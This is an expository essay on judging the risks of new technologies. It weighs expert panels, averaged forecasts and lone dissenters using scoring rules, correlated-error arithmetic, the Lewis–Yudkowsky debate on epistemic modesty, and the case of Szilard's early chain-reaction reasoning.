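# Expert judgement, aggregated forecasts and individual thinkers in assessing technological risk

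## Three ways to judge a technological risk

Technological risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely a machine, material or technique is to cause harm, and how much. For a familiar technology, assessors can rely mostly on past records, as insurers do when they price car cover from millions of accidents. A new technology has no such records yet, so somebody has to judge the risk instead. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, give the scarcity of hard data on many important uncertainties as one reason experts matter so much in the field.

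A judgement of technological risk can come from three sources. Expert judgement is an estimate from one or more people with specialist knowledge of the subject. An aggregate forecast is one number computed from many people's separate estimates, such as their mean or median. Those people may be experts, members of the public or superforecasters, who are generalists with some of the most accurate records in scored forecasting tournaments. Individual judgement is one person's estimate, based on their own reasoning and held even where most experts disagree. These sources can overlap, since a committee's report may rest on one member's calculation and a lone dissenter is often an expert. Still, people trust experts for what they know, an aggregate because errors cancel across many people, and an individual because the argument looks sound.

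It is hard to choose between these methods when a technology is new. There are few past cases, and sometimes none. The outcomes that matter most are rare, so a record without failures is weak evidence of safety. A machine that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 37 percent chance of completing its first 100 without a failure, and one that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90 percent chance. Feedback is slow, since nobody can judge whether a warning about the next thirty years was right until those years have passed. The people who know a technology best also tend to have a stake in it, because they build it, sell it or have made their names attacking it.

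The shortage of cases also weakens the standard remedy for a bad estimate, which is to look up the base rate, or how often something happens in comparable past cases. Psychologists call this the outside view. The inside view judges a case from its own details, as when an engineer traces each pump and valve of a reactor and adds up the ways they could fail. The outside view has a good record where it is available. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, recounts Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinicians with simple statistical rules across about 20 studies. The rules were more accurate in almost every study, which Meehl blamed partly on clinicians neglecting base rates. A later review of 136 such comparisons found the rules more accurate in 63, equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. But Kahneman and Klein add that such a rule needs a body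 of similar cases, and conditions that will not soon change and make it obsolete. A new technology usually offers neither. Even choosing the comparison class takes judgement, because a novel reactor belongs to the classes of all reactors, reactors with the same coolant and untried power plants, and each class has its own accident rate.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot refute a forecaster who gave failure a 10 percent chance, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about a tenth of them happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as a single number. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower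 scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose a new engine makes ten test flights and fails on one. Anna gave every flight a 10 percent chance of failure, so her calibration is perfect, and her score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09, where lower is better. Clara gave 80 percent to the flight that failed and 5 percent to each of the others, and she scores about 0.006. She did far better because she could tell the flights apart, while Anna's forecasts gave no indication of which one to cancel. Ben gave every flight 1 percent. He understated the danger tenfold but scores 0.098, only slightly worse than Anna. Had all ten flights gone well, he would have scored 0.0001 and Anna 0.01. A short record is therefore very weak evidence of who is good at estimating rare disasters, and it tends to favour whoever gives the lowest number.

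### What averaging does

The case for aggregate forecasts begins with a piece of algebra. Let three people guess a quantity whose true value is 110, and let them guess 80, 90 and 130. Their mean is 100, which misses by 10, while the guessers themselves miss by 30, 20 and 20. The general relation is:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the guesses

Here the average squared error is (900 + 400 + 400)/3, about 567. The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, (400 + 100 + 900)/3, about 467. The difference is 100, the square of the mean's error. The same relation holds for any set of guesses. Each guess's distance from the truth is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over the guessers eliminates the cross term, because signed distances from a mean add up to zero.

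Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, calls this identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Because the spread is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the guessers' average squared error. The same holds for probability forecasts judged by the Brier score, which is a squared error, but the theorem does not apply to the median. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 1, 2 and 90 percent, and it happens. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the mean of 31 percent scores 0.48, the forecasters average 0.65, and the median of 2 percent scores 0.96. If the event does not happen, the median scores much better than the mean. So when a few people are alarmed and most are calm, the choice between mean and median largely determines the combined forecast before anyone examines the arguments.

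The identity does not guarantee that more varied crowds are more accurate, though people often read it that way. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), which proves the result for a wider family of error measures, explains that variety helps only if the average individual error stays the same, and adding more varied guessers can raise that error. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economic forecasters and found larger crowd errors where the forecasts were more spread out, as one would expect if hard questions both mislead forecasters and increase their disagreement. The crowd's advantage over its members was moderate.

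The mean also need not be close to the truth. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes three experiments, each with over a hundred estimates, on the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The crowd's mean was off by 16.5, 1.8 and 28.4 percent respectively, and the best individual guess by 0.9, 0.4 and 2 percent, according to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022). These results support relying on a lone judge less than they appear to, because a few of a hundred guesses will land near the truth by luck, and nobody knew beforehand which ones would. But someone with good reason to think they are better than the typical guesser has so far been given no reason to defer to the crowd. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* therefore denies that the identity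 supports epistemic modesty, the rule that one's own view should count for no more than that of any equally qualified person.

### When a hundred judges are worth three

How much an average gains depends on whether the judges make separate mistakes. Page's slides break the expected squared error of the mean into a squared bias, which no number of judges reduces, and two further terms for the variance of the judges' errors and the covariance between them. If all n judges have the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation r, those two terms combine into:

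variance of the average = variance of one judge × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the variance of their average shrinks towards zero as more judges are added. If r is 0.3, the variance always stays above 30% of a single judge's. A hundred such judges reduce it to 30.7%, the same as about 3.3 independent judges would, and adding a million more would still not match 3.4 independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

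Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges share because they use the same evidence, training or assumptions. Measuring them requires questions with known answers. Cooke and Kallen used panels of experts from risk studies run at Delft, and recorded whether each expert's median estimate for each question fell above or below the true value. In the panel they worked through, every expert's errors correlated positively with the other experts' errors.

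Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this more fully, though for AI language models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9 percent of those. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Groups of ten human annotators, simulated from the same kind of data, were worth between 4 and 6 independent votes. These results do not establish r for a panel of physicists or engineers, but they show that unanimity can be weak evidence that an answer is correct, and that judges from rival organisations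 may share most of their mistakes.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much an outsider adds. Adding one more expert to the hundred above, with the same correlation of 0.3, raises the panel's worth by less than a thousandth of a judge. Adding one person who is as accurate as a single expert, but whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, raises it by a whole judge, from about 3.3 to 4.3, provided the combined estimate gives that person nearly a quarter of the weight. This is a reason to listen to people who reason alone, but it depends entirely on their accuracy. A dissenter whose error variance is ten times an expert's adds only a tenth of a judge.

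Votes on yes-or-no questions behave in a similar way. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the best-known result in this area, his jury theorem. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the chance that the majority is right grows with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Voters may not be independent even when they vote in secret. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters who never meet still share evidence, concepts and methods, which make them right together or wrong together. One can try to repair the theorem by holding the shared evidence fixed, but on some questions that evidence is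 misleading, and each voter's chance of being right drops below one half. If that chance is 40 percent, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers the figure further.

### When experience makes an expert

None of the formulas so far measures how good a single expert is. Kahneman had spent his career studying the failures of intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied its successes among fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive. People who pick stocks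 or make long-range political forecasts meet neither, and experience does not make their intuitions reliable. In both groups, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under specifiable conditions.

Only some judgements about technological risk meet these conditions. An engineer who tests valves sees hundreds of them fail, soon and unmistakably, and has every opportunity to become a good judge of valves. The same engineer may well be asked how likely a whole plant is to melt down, or a technology to cause a catastrophe within thirty years. Feedback on those questions is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", as Kahneman and Klein say it is for professionals' long-term judgements. They use the term fractionated expertise for skill at some of a profession's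 tasks but not others, and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman saw fractionated expertise as a source of overconfidence, because people carry the confidence they have earned on one task over to another. Klein was more hopeful because of the experts he had studied. He found that engineers typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence.

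Both conditions, however, concern intuition, which works by recognising patterns. A physicist can calculate how much energy a reaction will release without having seen the reaction before. The calculation relies on measurements and laws that other people have tested many times, and the result can hold for a device nobody has built. But the calculation can also leave out a crucial process, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the omission. Explicit calculation is the best hope for an individual who defies a consensus, because others can check each step, whatever that person's standing. Whether they do check, and whether they can tell a sound calculation from one that is merely presented with confidence, depends on people and institutions.

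In theory, experts need regular feedback to judge well, averaged forecasts need errors that are at least partly independent, and an individual thinker needs an argument that captures what matters. A new technology can violate all three conditions at once. When physicists, engineers and forecasters had to give numerical estimates of such a risk before the outcome was known, whose estimates came closest, and could anyone have told at the time which to trust?

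## The argument for deferring to experts and the argument for reasoning alone

Someone judging a danger before anyone knows the outcome can defer to the people who know most about it or follow the argument that seems soundest. Two essays published within days of each other in October 2017 defend one policy each. Gregory Lewis, who was researching global biological risks, argued for deference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on artificial intelligence and decision theory, argued that an informed outsider can sometimes know better than an institution full of experts.

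### Lewis's case for deference

Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, holds that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right about the question. In his first example, two peers, Adam and Beatrice, have told each other all their reasons but still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. A bystander who knows only this has no reason to favour either of them and should settle on 0.6. Adam knows no more than the bystander about whether he or Beatrice is more reliable, and being Adam is no reason to favour his own view, so he should settle on 0.6 too.

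Two people estimate the probability that a tree is an oak, one at 0.4 and the other at 0.8. The Diversity Prediction Theorem implies that the Brier score of their average forecast, 0.6, will be 0.04 lower, and so better, than the average of their two scores, whether or not the tree is an oak. The person whose forecast is nearer the truth would score better by keeping it than by moving to 0.6, but neither knows which of them that is.

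Lewis argues that Adam's own reasons already produced the 0.8, so moving to 0.6 does not throw them away. If Adam then edges back up because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he counts the leaves twice.

Lewis extends the argument from one peer to a consensus by adding more people. In his toy model, the error of the average falls with the square root of their number, so the average of a hundred guesses has a tenth of the error of one guess. This assumes that the guesses scatter independently around the truth, and correlated errors would make the gain much smaller. Specialists also know more than Adam. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock, and someone who has read the clock learns nothing from the sundial. He concludes that belief should follow an idealised expert consensus, the view experts would reach without their biases and gaps in knowledge.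 In practice, this means finding the group best placed to answer and adopting its answer if it agrees on one. If it doesn't, one should have little confidence in any answer.

People who reject a consensus usually offer a reason the experts went wrong, such as ideology or a poor record of prediction. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Economists' bad forecasts give a critic no advantage unless the critic forecasts better, and the ideology that sways economists can sway amateurs too. Anyone who thinks they have new evidence can publish it and see whether experts change their minds. Lewis also suggests that a contrarian and a sceptic bet on how a hired expert will react to the argument, with the loser paying the expert's fee. Such tests are inexpensive, but they measure whether an argument persuades experts, who may judge a sound argument unfairly.

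Averaging estimates also goes wrong when people hold different evidence. Lewis cites an example from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two people each see one of two tossed coins, and both see heads. Each gives a probability of one half that both coins are heads, so the average is also one half. But once they hear each other's answers, both should be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have answered zero. Similarly, two inspectors assessing a plant's risk may each find a different one of its two safeguards broken. Each may still think the plant fairly safe, though their combined evidence shows that neither safeguard works.

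### Equal weight and right reasons

Philosophers had been arguing about cases like Adam's for years. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls Lewis's starting point the equal weight view, which says you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Elga's main argument is that denying this leads to absurdity. Suppose Adam at first regards Beatrice as his equal, but in every disagreement gives himself a 70 percent chance of being right. After a hundred disagreements, he will believe he was right in about 70 of them and conclude that he has the better track record, though nobody has checked any of the answers. Brian Weatherson, a critic of the equal weight view, counts David Christensen and Richard Feldman among its other defenders.

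Kelly is the best-known opponent of the equal weight view. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), he considers two spectators with equally good eyesight who each see a different horse win a close race. Both should suspend judgement, as the equal weight view requires. But a dispute over a body of evidence is different, because one side may have weighed the evidence correctly. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30 percent, and two people misread it and arrive at 70 and 90. On the equal weight view, both should now adopt a probability of 80 percent, and this belief counts as reasonable even though it rests only on two mistakes. Kelly had earlier defended the right-reasons view, on which a person who has assessed the evidence correctly may stand firm against a peer who has not. In 2010 he argued for a milder position, on which the reasonable belief depends on both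 the original evidence and what other people make of it.

Kelly's objection works as a standard for judging beliefs, but it does little to help someone decide what to believe, because people who misread evidence also think they have read it correctly. Lewis wants a rule that makes people more accurate on average when they cannot tell which of them has made the mistake. People can apply the right-reasons view when others can check their reasoning, as with a published calculation.

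Elga denies that giving peers equal weight means suspending judgement about everything that clever and well-informed friends disagree on. People who disagree about a large question often disagree about many related ones. Once one of them sets aside everything in dispute, they may have no basis left for regarding the other as a peer. Disputes about a new technology are often like this. A physicist who thinks a reactor design is dangerous and an engineer who thinks it is safe may also disagree about how far to trust models, tests and the record of older reactors, which would leave them no agreed way to decide whether they are peers.

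### Yudkowsky's test of incentives

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) says he would not try to outguess the market on next month's price of a large company's shares. Any trader who spots an error in the price can profit from it, and the trading corrects the price. Feedback is fast and no committee can veto the correction, so an amateur who thinks they see a mispriced share is probably wrong. Few other institutions work like this. Where the people in charge gain nothing by correcting an error, and the people who would gain cannot correct it, the error can last for decades even if many outsiders know about it. Yudkowsky would therefore assess any consensus by asking whether the field's incentives would have led someone to correct a mistake.

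He also rejects the symmetry between Adam and Beatrice as a general model of disagreement. Many people who are dreaming believe they are awake, but someone who is awake has evidence the dreamer lacks, and should use it. Similarly, a person who has practised good methods of reasoning and checked the results has evidence about their own reliability. Lewis agrees that more reliable people deserve more weight, but the two disagree about how far people can trust their own assessment of their reliability.

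Poor incentives can let an error survive among experts, but they don't show that the experts have made one. Yudkowsky accepts this. An outsider therefore still needs a specific argument against the experts and a reason to trust that argument. Lewis adds that bad incentives seldom make experts less reliable than amateurs. For example, a drug company wants favourable trial results whether or not its drug works, but it gets them more easily if the drug works.

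Yudkowsky's other main example is his wife's severe winter depression, which ordinary lightboxes had not relieved. He could find no study of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 putting up 130 LED bulbs at home. Her symptoms mostly lifted in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient without a comparison group can't establish that the treatment works. But he could try it cheaply and fairly safely without settling whether doctors would already have thought of it, whereas no such trial can show whether a reactor will melt down.

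### What the Bank of Japan example proves

Yudkowsky's leading example is Japan's central bank, which he believed was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, since he was not an economist. He had been reading economics bloggers, including Scott Sumner, whose reasoning seemed right to him. He also saw little incentive to correct the policy. The Bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and investors who knew better could not profit, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. In April 2013 the Bank, under a new governor, began buying bonds with newly created money on a huge scale. According to Yudkowsky, real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) then grew by 2.3 percent, after a downward trend. He put the cost of the old policy at trillions of dollars.

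In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) checked this against official data. Apart from the Great Recession, real GDP had not been falling before 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in its trend afterwards. Inflation did not settle at the Bank's 2 percent target in those later years. Brookings' *Abenomics preliminary analysis and outlook* puts real growth from 1993 to 2012 at a slow but positive average of 0.8 percent a year.

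The policy may have had an effect even if the trend did not change, since growth might have slowed without it. The economists Hausman and Wieland estimated in 2014 that the government's whole economic programme had added 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2013, with monetary policy responsible for up to one point. In *Overcoming the Lost Decades?* (2015) they called the real effects modest. Output in 2015 looked likely to be at least 1 percent below what forecasters had expected before the programme began, though a rise in consumption tax had worked against the stimulus. They still thought the monetary expansion had most likely been worthwhile.

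The Bank later reviewed its own record. *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, a speech by the Bank's governor (Ueda, 2024), said that the unconventional measures had raised activity and prices "to some extent", though their effects were uncertain. The journalist Leika Kihara reports the review's estimate that the stimulus raised the level of GDP by 1.3 to 1.8 percent on average. Japan's GDP was then about $5 trillion, so the gain was roughly $65 to $90 billion a year. If Japan had forgone that much in each of the 15 years of deflation before 2013, the loss would be about $1.0 to $1.4 trillion. That is less than Yudkowsky claimed, though a stimulus large enough to reach the inflation target might have raised GDP more.

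Yudkowsky was probably right that the Bank should have created more money, but the growth figures he cites do not prove it. He misjudged the result of his own test, which is a reason for caution about any individual's account of their past successes. He admits that the example is cherry-picked, and that it was an unfair test of modesty because governments tend to adopt only those of his ideas that are already mainstream. Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank. The same friend remembered failures, including Yudkowsky's support for a theory of obesity that he later considered badly wrong, and had won money from him by betting on faster progress in AI. A few remembered successes and failures are not enough to estimate his success rate.

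### Choosing between rival experts

Because eminent economists had made the same criticism, Yudkowsky was a layperson choosing between two groups of experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can do this well and lists five kinds of evidence to use.

- **The rivals' arguments.** A layperson may not follow the technical steps but can notice who answers objections and who avoids them. Skilled debaters can look good this way even when they are wrong.
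- **The number of other experts on each side.** Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence.
- **Appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials.** In the Japanese dispute both sides had excellent credentials.
- **Interests and biases.** Yudkowsky's test of incentives belongs here, although he looks for missing rewards as well as for motives to mislead.
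- **Track records.** Goldman thinks these may be the layperson's best evidence. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right.

Yudkowsky relied on track records when he trusted bloggers whose earlier predictions he had seen come true. Track records are often missing for a new technology, though someone who warns of a distant catastrophe may have made shorter-term predictions that can already be checked.

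Deferring to experts is also harder when the experts who disagree come from different fields. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, would have said yes. Lewis suggests asking which field the question really belongs to, whether experts in one field change their minds after talking to experts in the other, and what third parties with access to both decided. The American and German governments, for instance, took the physicists' view seriously. But recognising this as a question for physicists requires some knowledge of physics, and Lewis admits that sorting experts in this way comes close to reasoning about the question directly. Government decisions also come late, after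 somebody has persuaded the government, and in this case they were secret.

As a compromise, he suggests using your own reasoning to divide a question into parts and then adopting the experts' answer on each part. For example, astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration that space travel required, but only the rocket scientists knew whether a rocket could produce it, so the astronomers' doubts about space travel deserved little weight. This method uses expert knowledge without accepting every expert's overall verdict, but a mistake in dividing up the question can still lead to a wrong answer.

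### When everyone defers

Deference works only if some people report what they think independently. Suppose Beatrice follows Lewis's advice and moves from 0.4 to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, whose own estimate is 0.4, averages the three numbers and gets 0.6. This counts Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's 0.6 is already the average of her original estimate and Adam's. If Charlie had known her original estimate, he would have got 0.53.

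Economists call an extreme form of this an information cascade. In a simple example, people judge one after another whether a machine is safe. Nobody leans either way at the start. Each person has private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the first two people call the machine safe, the third should agree even if their own evidence points to danger, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third verdict and is in the same position, as is everyone who follows.

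The first two people are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time. Otherwise their evidence cancels out and the next two people start afresh, assuming that anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 9/(9 + 49), or about 16 percent, however many people join it. If 101 people each reported their own evidence instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in 50,000 cases.

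Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers. One is an impression, or credence "by my lights", based on your own evidence and reasoning. The other is an all-things-considered belief, which also takes account of what other people think. He says people should usually report the impression and act on the belief. Beatrice would then tell Charlie 0.4, and he would average correctly. An engineer whose own analysis suggests a part will fail would still give the review board that estimate, even if they trust colleagues who disagree.

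This fixes the double counting if people keep the two numbers apart and say which one they are giving. It does less to ensure that anyone forms a careful impression, because that takes work and people who will act on the consensus anyway have less reason to do it. Lewis concedes that if everyone relied on others to do this work, nobody would discover anything. He quotes Scott Sumner, the economist and blogger Yudkowsky trusted on Japan, who seems to manage both. Sumner argues for his own theory but thinks that, if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis suspects that few people could spend a career on an idea they thought was probably wrong, and that original researchers may have to be overconfident. Keeping impressions separate also does not remove correlated errors.

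### Whether modesty defeats itself

Lewis reports that only a minority of the people he would count as experts, including epistemologists, accept a view like his, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and stop being modest. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this objection refutes any view that requires people to give ground in every disagreement, including disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. He therefore exempts that one subject. Lewis does the same and calls the exemption inelegant.

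In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson points out that defenders of equal weight cannot use the simpler defence that their critics are wrong about disagreement and therefore not experts on it. Equal weight forbids discounting an opponent's expertise because of their answer to the disputed question. Lewis replies that many critics may only be defending a person's right to stand firm, without claiming that doing so improves accuracy. He also notes that a rule can be good even if its followers should not believe in it. The exemption does look arbitrary, but the objection only threatens modesty as a universal rule. Someone deciding whether to trust a panel of engineers can look at how accurate such panels have been, without needing a general theory of disagreement.

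### What each side would expect from history

Lewis doubts that anyone can reliably tell when the experts are wrong. He compares the best-known contrarians to venture capitalists, who do better than chance but are still wrong more often than right. He gives this as an impression, without a count. If he is right, a full tally of past warnings and dismissals should favour the consensus of the relevant specialists. The dissenters who turned out to be right should also mostly have persuaded those specialists soon after showing them the evidence.

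Yudkowsky would expect expert errors to cluster where correcting them is unrewarded or penalised, such as in an agency under pressure to launch on schedule, and he would expect an observer to be able to identify such places beforehand. A forecasting tournament with quick scoring and open entry rewards people for correcting errors, and both men would expect most individuals to do worse than the aggregate there.

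Lewis and Yudkowsky differ most over what a scientist should do after reaching an alarming conclusion alone, from a calculation that colleagues have not yet checked. Lewis would have the scientist show colleagues the calculation and keep their own confidence low until the colleagues respond. Yudkowsky would have the scientist first ask whether anyone else had a reason to look for the danger. If nobody did, the lack of expert warnings would be little evidence against the calculation.

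## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1939

Leo Szilard is the best-known example of a scientist who reached an alarming conclusion alone and turned out to be right. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis in Berlin that spring and had not yet worked on atomic nuclei, soon thought of doing it with a chain reaction. A team in Chicago produced one in December 1942. But Rutherford's claim was narrower than the usual story suggests, and Szilard spent five years looking for a chain reaction in the wrong elements.

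### What Rutherford ruled out

Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms hold far more energy than any chemical fuel, but they did not know how to release it in useful amounts. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), while a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts. But nuclei are tiny targets, and they repel protons because both carry a positive charge. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) puts the success rate at one proton in a hundred million. If each proton carried 1 MeV, the experimenters used 100 million MeV to release 17 MeV, about a six-millionth of the energy they put in.

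Rutherford was discussing such experiments when he spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Accounts of his words differ. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the report in *The Times*, in which he called the process "very poor and inefficient" and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. According to a 1939 biography, he went further and said that atomic energy was unlikely ever to have commercial value. He was right about proton beams, but the word "ever" was a guess about discoveries that nobody had yet made.

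The historian John Jenkin has argued, in an account summarised by Backreaction, that Rutherford saw that neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to postpone a terrible new weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped nobody would succeed until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But in January 1936 he told a lecture audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" for obtaining energy, if someone could produce them using little energy. If he had been trying to hide the danger, he would hardly have pointed out the most promising route to it. More likely he believed what he said in 1933 and overstated it a little.

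### What Szilard knew and what he guessed

Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. His *Reminiscences* (1968), recorded on tape around 1960, describes how the answer came to him as he crossed a London street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two could strike other nuclei and release four, and the four could release eight. Ten such steps give about a thousand neutrons and twenty about a million, as a colleague of Szilard's explains in an interview for Web of Stories. The reaction would supply its own projectiles, so the waste that made proton beams hopeless would no longer matter.

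In practice some neutrons escape, and other nuclei absorb some without releasing any more. If each reaction releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them cause another reaction, then each reaction leads to

k = ν × p

further reactions. The chain dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. With two neutrons per reaction, more than half must cause another reaction. A larger lump of material helps, because neutrons escape through its surface, and the surface grows more slowly than the volume. There is therefore a critical size above which the chain sustains itself. Szilard set out these principles in patent applications that he began filing in March 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities, and he gave the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret.

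Szilard argued soundly that if a suitable element existed, enough of it would sustain a chain reaction. Any physicist could check this reasoning without trusting his judgement, and it did not contradict what Rutherford had shown about protons. But Szilard was guessing about whether such an element existed.

Szilard guessed that beryllium could sustain a chain reaction. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron into which it could break. The extra mass would turn into energy, so a passing neutron might be enough to break the nucleus apart and free another neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Szilard's 1934 patent application also named uranium and thorium as elements with energy to release. He inferred this from the alpha particles (helium nuclei) that both elements emit, which gave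 him no reason to expect neutrons from them, so the application was less prophetic than it now looks.

The street-crossing story may also leave out a false start. Badash and colleagues write that Szilard visited Rutherford and proposed a chain reaction using alpha particles and protons, which would have been as inefficient as the experiments Rutherford had described. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out. The historians suggest this rebuff may have turned Szilard's attention to neutrons.

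Szilard took his idea to other physicists, roughly as Lewis would advise, but few were enthusiastic. He then tried to raise £2,000 to have someone test all 92 elements in turn. The chemist Michael Polanyi thought the experiment worth doing, but Szilard never raised the money. In 1938 Szilard tested indium, which had shown puzzling radioactivity, and found an ordinary explanation for it. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

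### If someone had polled physicists in 1934

Badash and colleagues quote statements on atomic energy that eleven scientists other than Szilard made between September 1933 and January 1936. Seven were doubtful, including Rutherford, Einstein and Niels Bohr, who said in 1936 that the goal seemed to grow more remote as knowledge advanced. The other four either expected success or declined to rule it out. One of them, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, said in 1934 that the problem would be solved if anyone found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons. Szilard had identified the same condition but kept it secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture.

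These eleven are not a fair sample, since they are only the people whose remarks reached print, but they give some idea of what a poll might have found. Suppose the seven doubters had given atomic power a 1 percent chance within ten years and the other four had given it 20 percent. The median would have been 1 percent and the mean about 8 percent. Either figure would have been defensible, because nobody knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction.

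A poll would have been more useful if it had split the question, as Lewis recommends. Most physicists would probably have agreed, as Landau did, that a chain reaction would grow if each neutron released two more, but they could only have guessed whether any element behaved that way. The answers would have shown that the uncertainty was about something experiments could settle, and that £2,000 might be enough to start them. Even a 1 percent chance would have been a good reason to pay for the tests, but not to organise a defence against atomic bombs.

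### What the field missed

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already doing something close to Szilard's survey, bombarding one element after another with neutrons and recording the radioactivity that followed. Uranium, the heaviest known element, produced several kinds of beta radiation. When a nucleus emits a beta particle, it moves one place up the periodic table, so the group seemed to have made elements heavier than uranium. Fermi thought it too early to claim this, but newspapers announced it. In fact, some of the uranium nuclei had been splitting in two.

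That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi's group had compared the new substances only with elements near uranium in the periodic table, and suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. This was the reaction Szilard's chain needed, but Noddack did not propose a chain reaction. She did not offer a calculation or test her idea, and the leading laboratories did not pursue it. Badash and colleagues write that speculation about heavy nuclei splitting seems to have been absent in these years, but this overlooks Noddack.

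Yudkowsky's test of incentives would not have found this error. Most physicists were not trying to build a source of power and had little reason to look for one, but they had good reason to explain the uranium results, and rival laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris worked on them for four years. Between 1935 and 1938 chemists tried to identify as many as sixteen sources of radioactivity in bombarded uranium and assigned ten of them to elements heavier than uranium. They made the same mistake because they all assumed that bombardment could remove only small pieces from a heavy nucleus. No nuclear reaction they knew of had knocked out anything larger than an alpha particle, which has less than 2 percent of uranium's mass.

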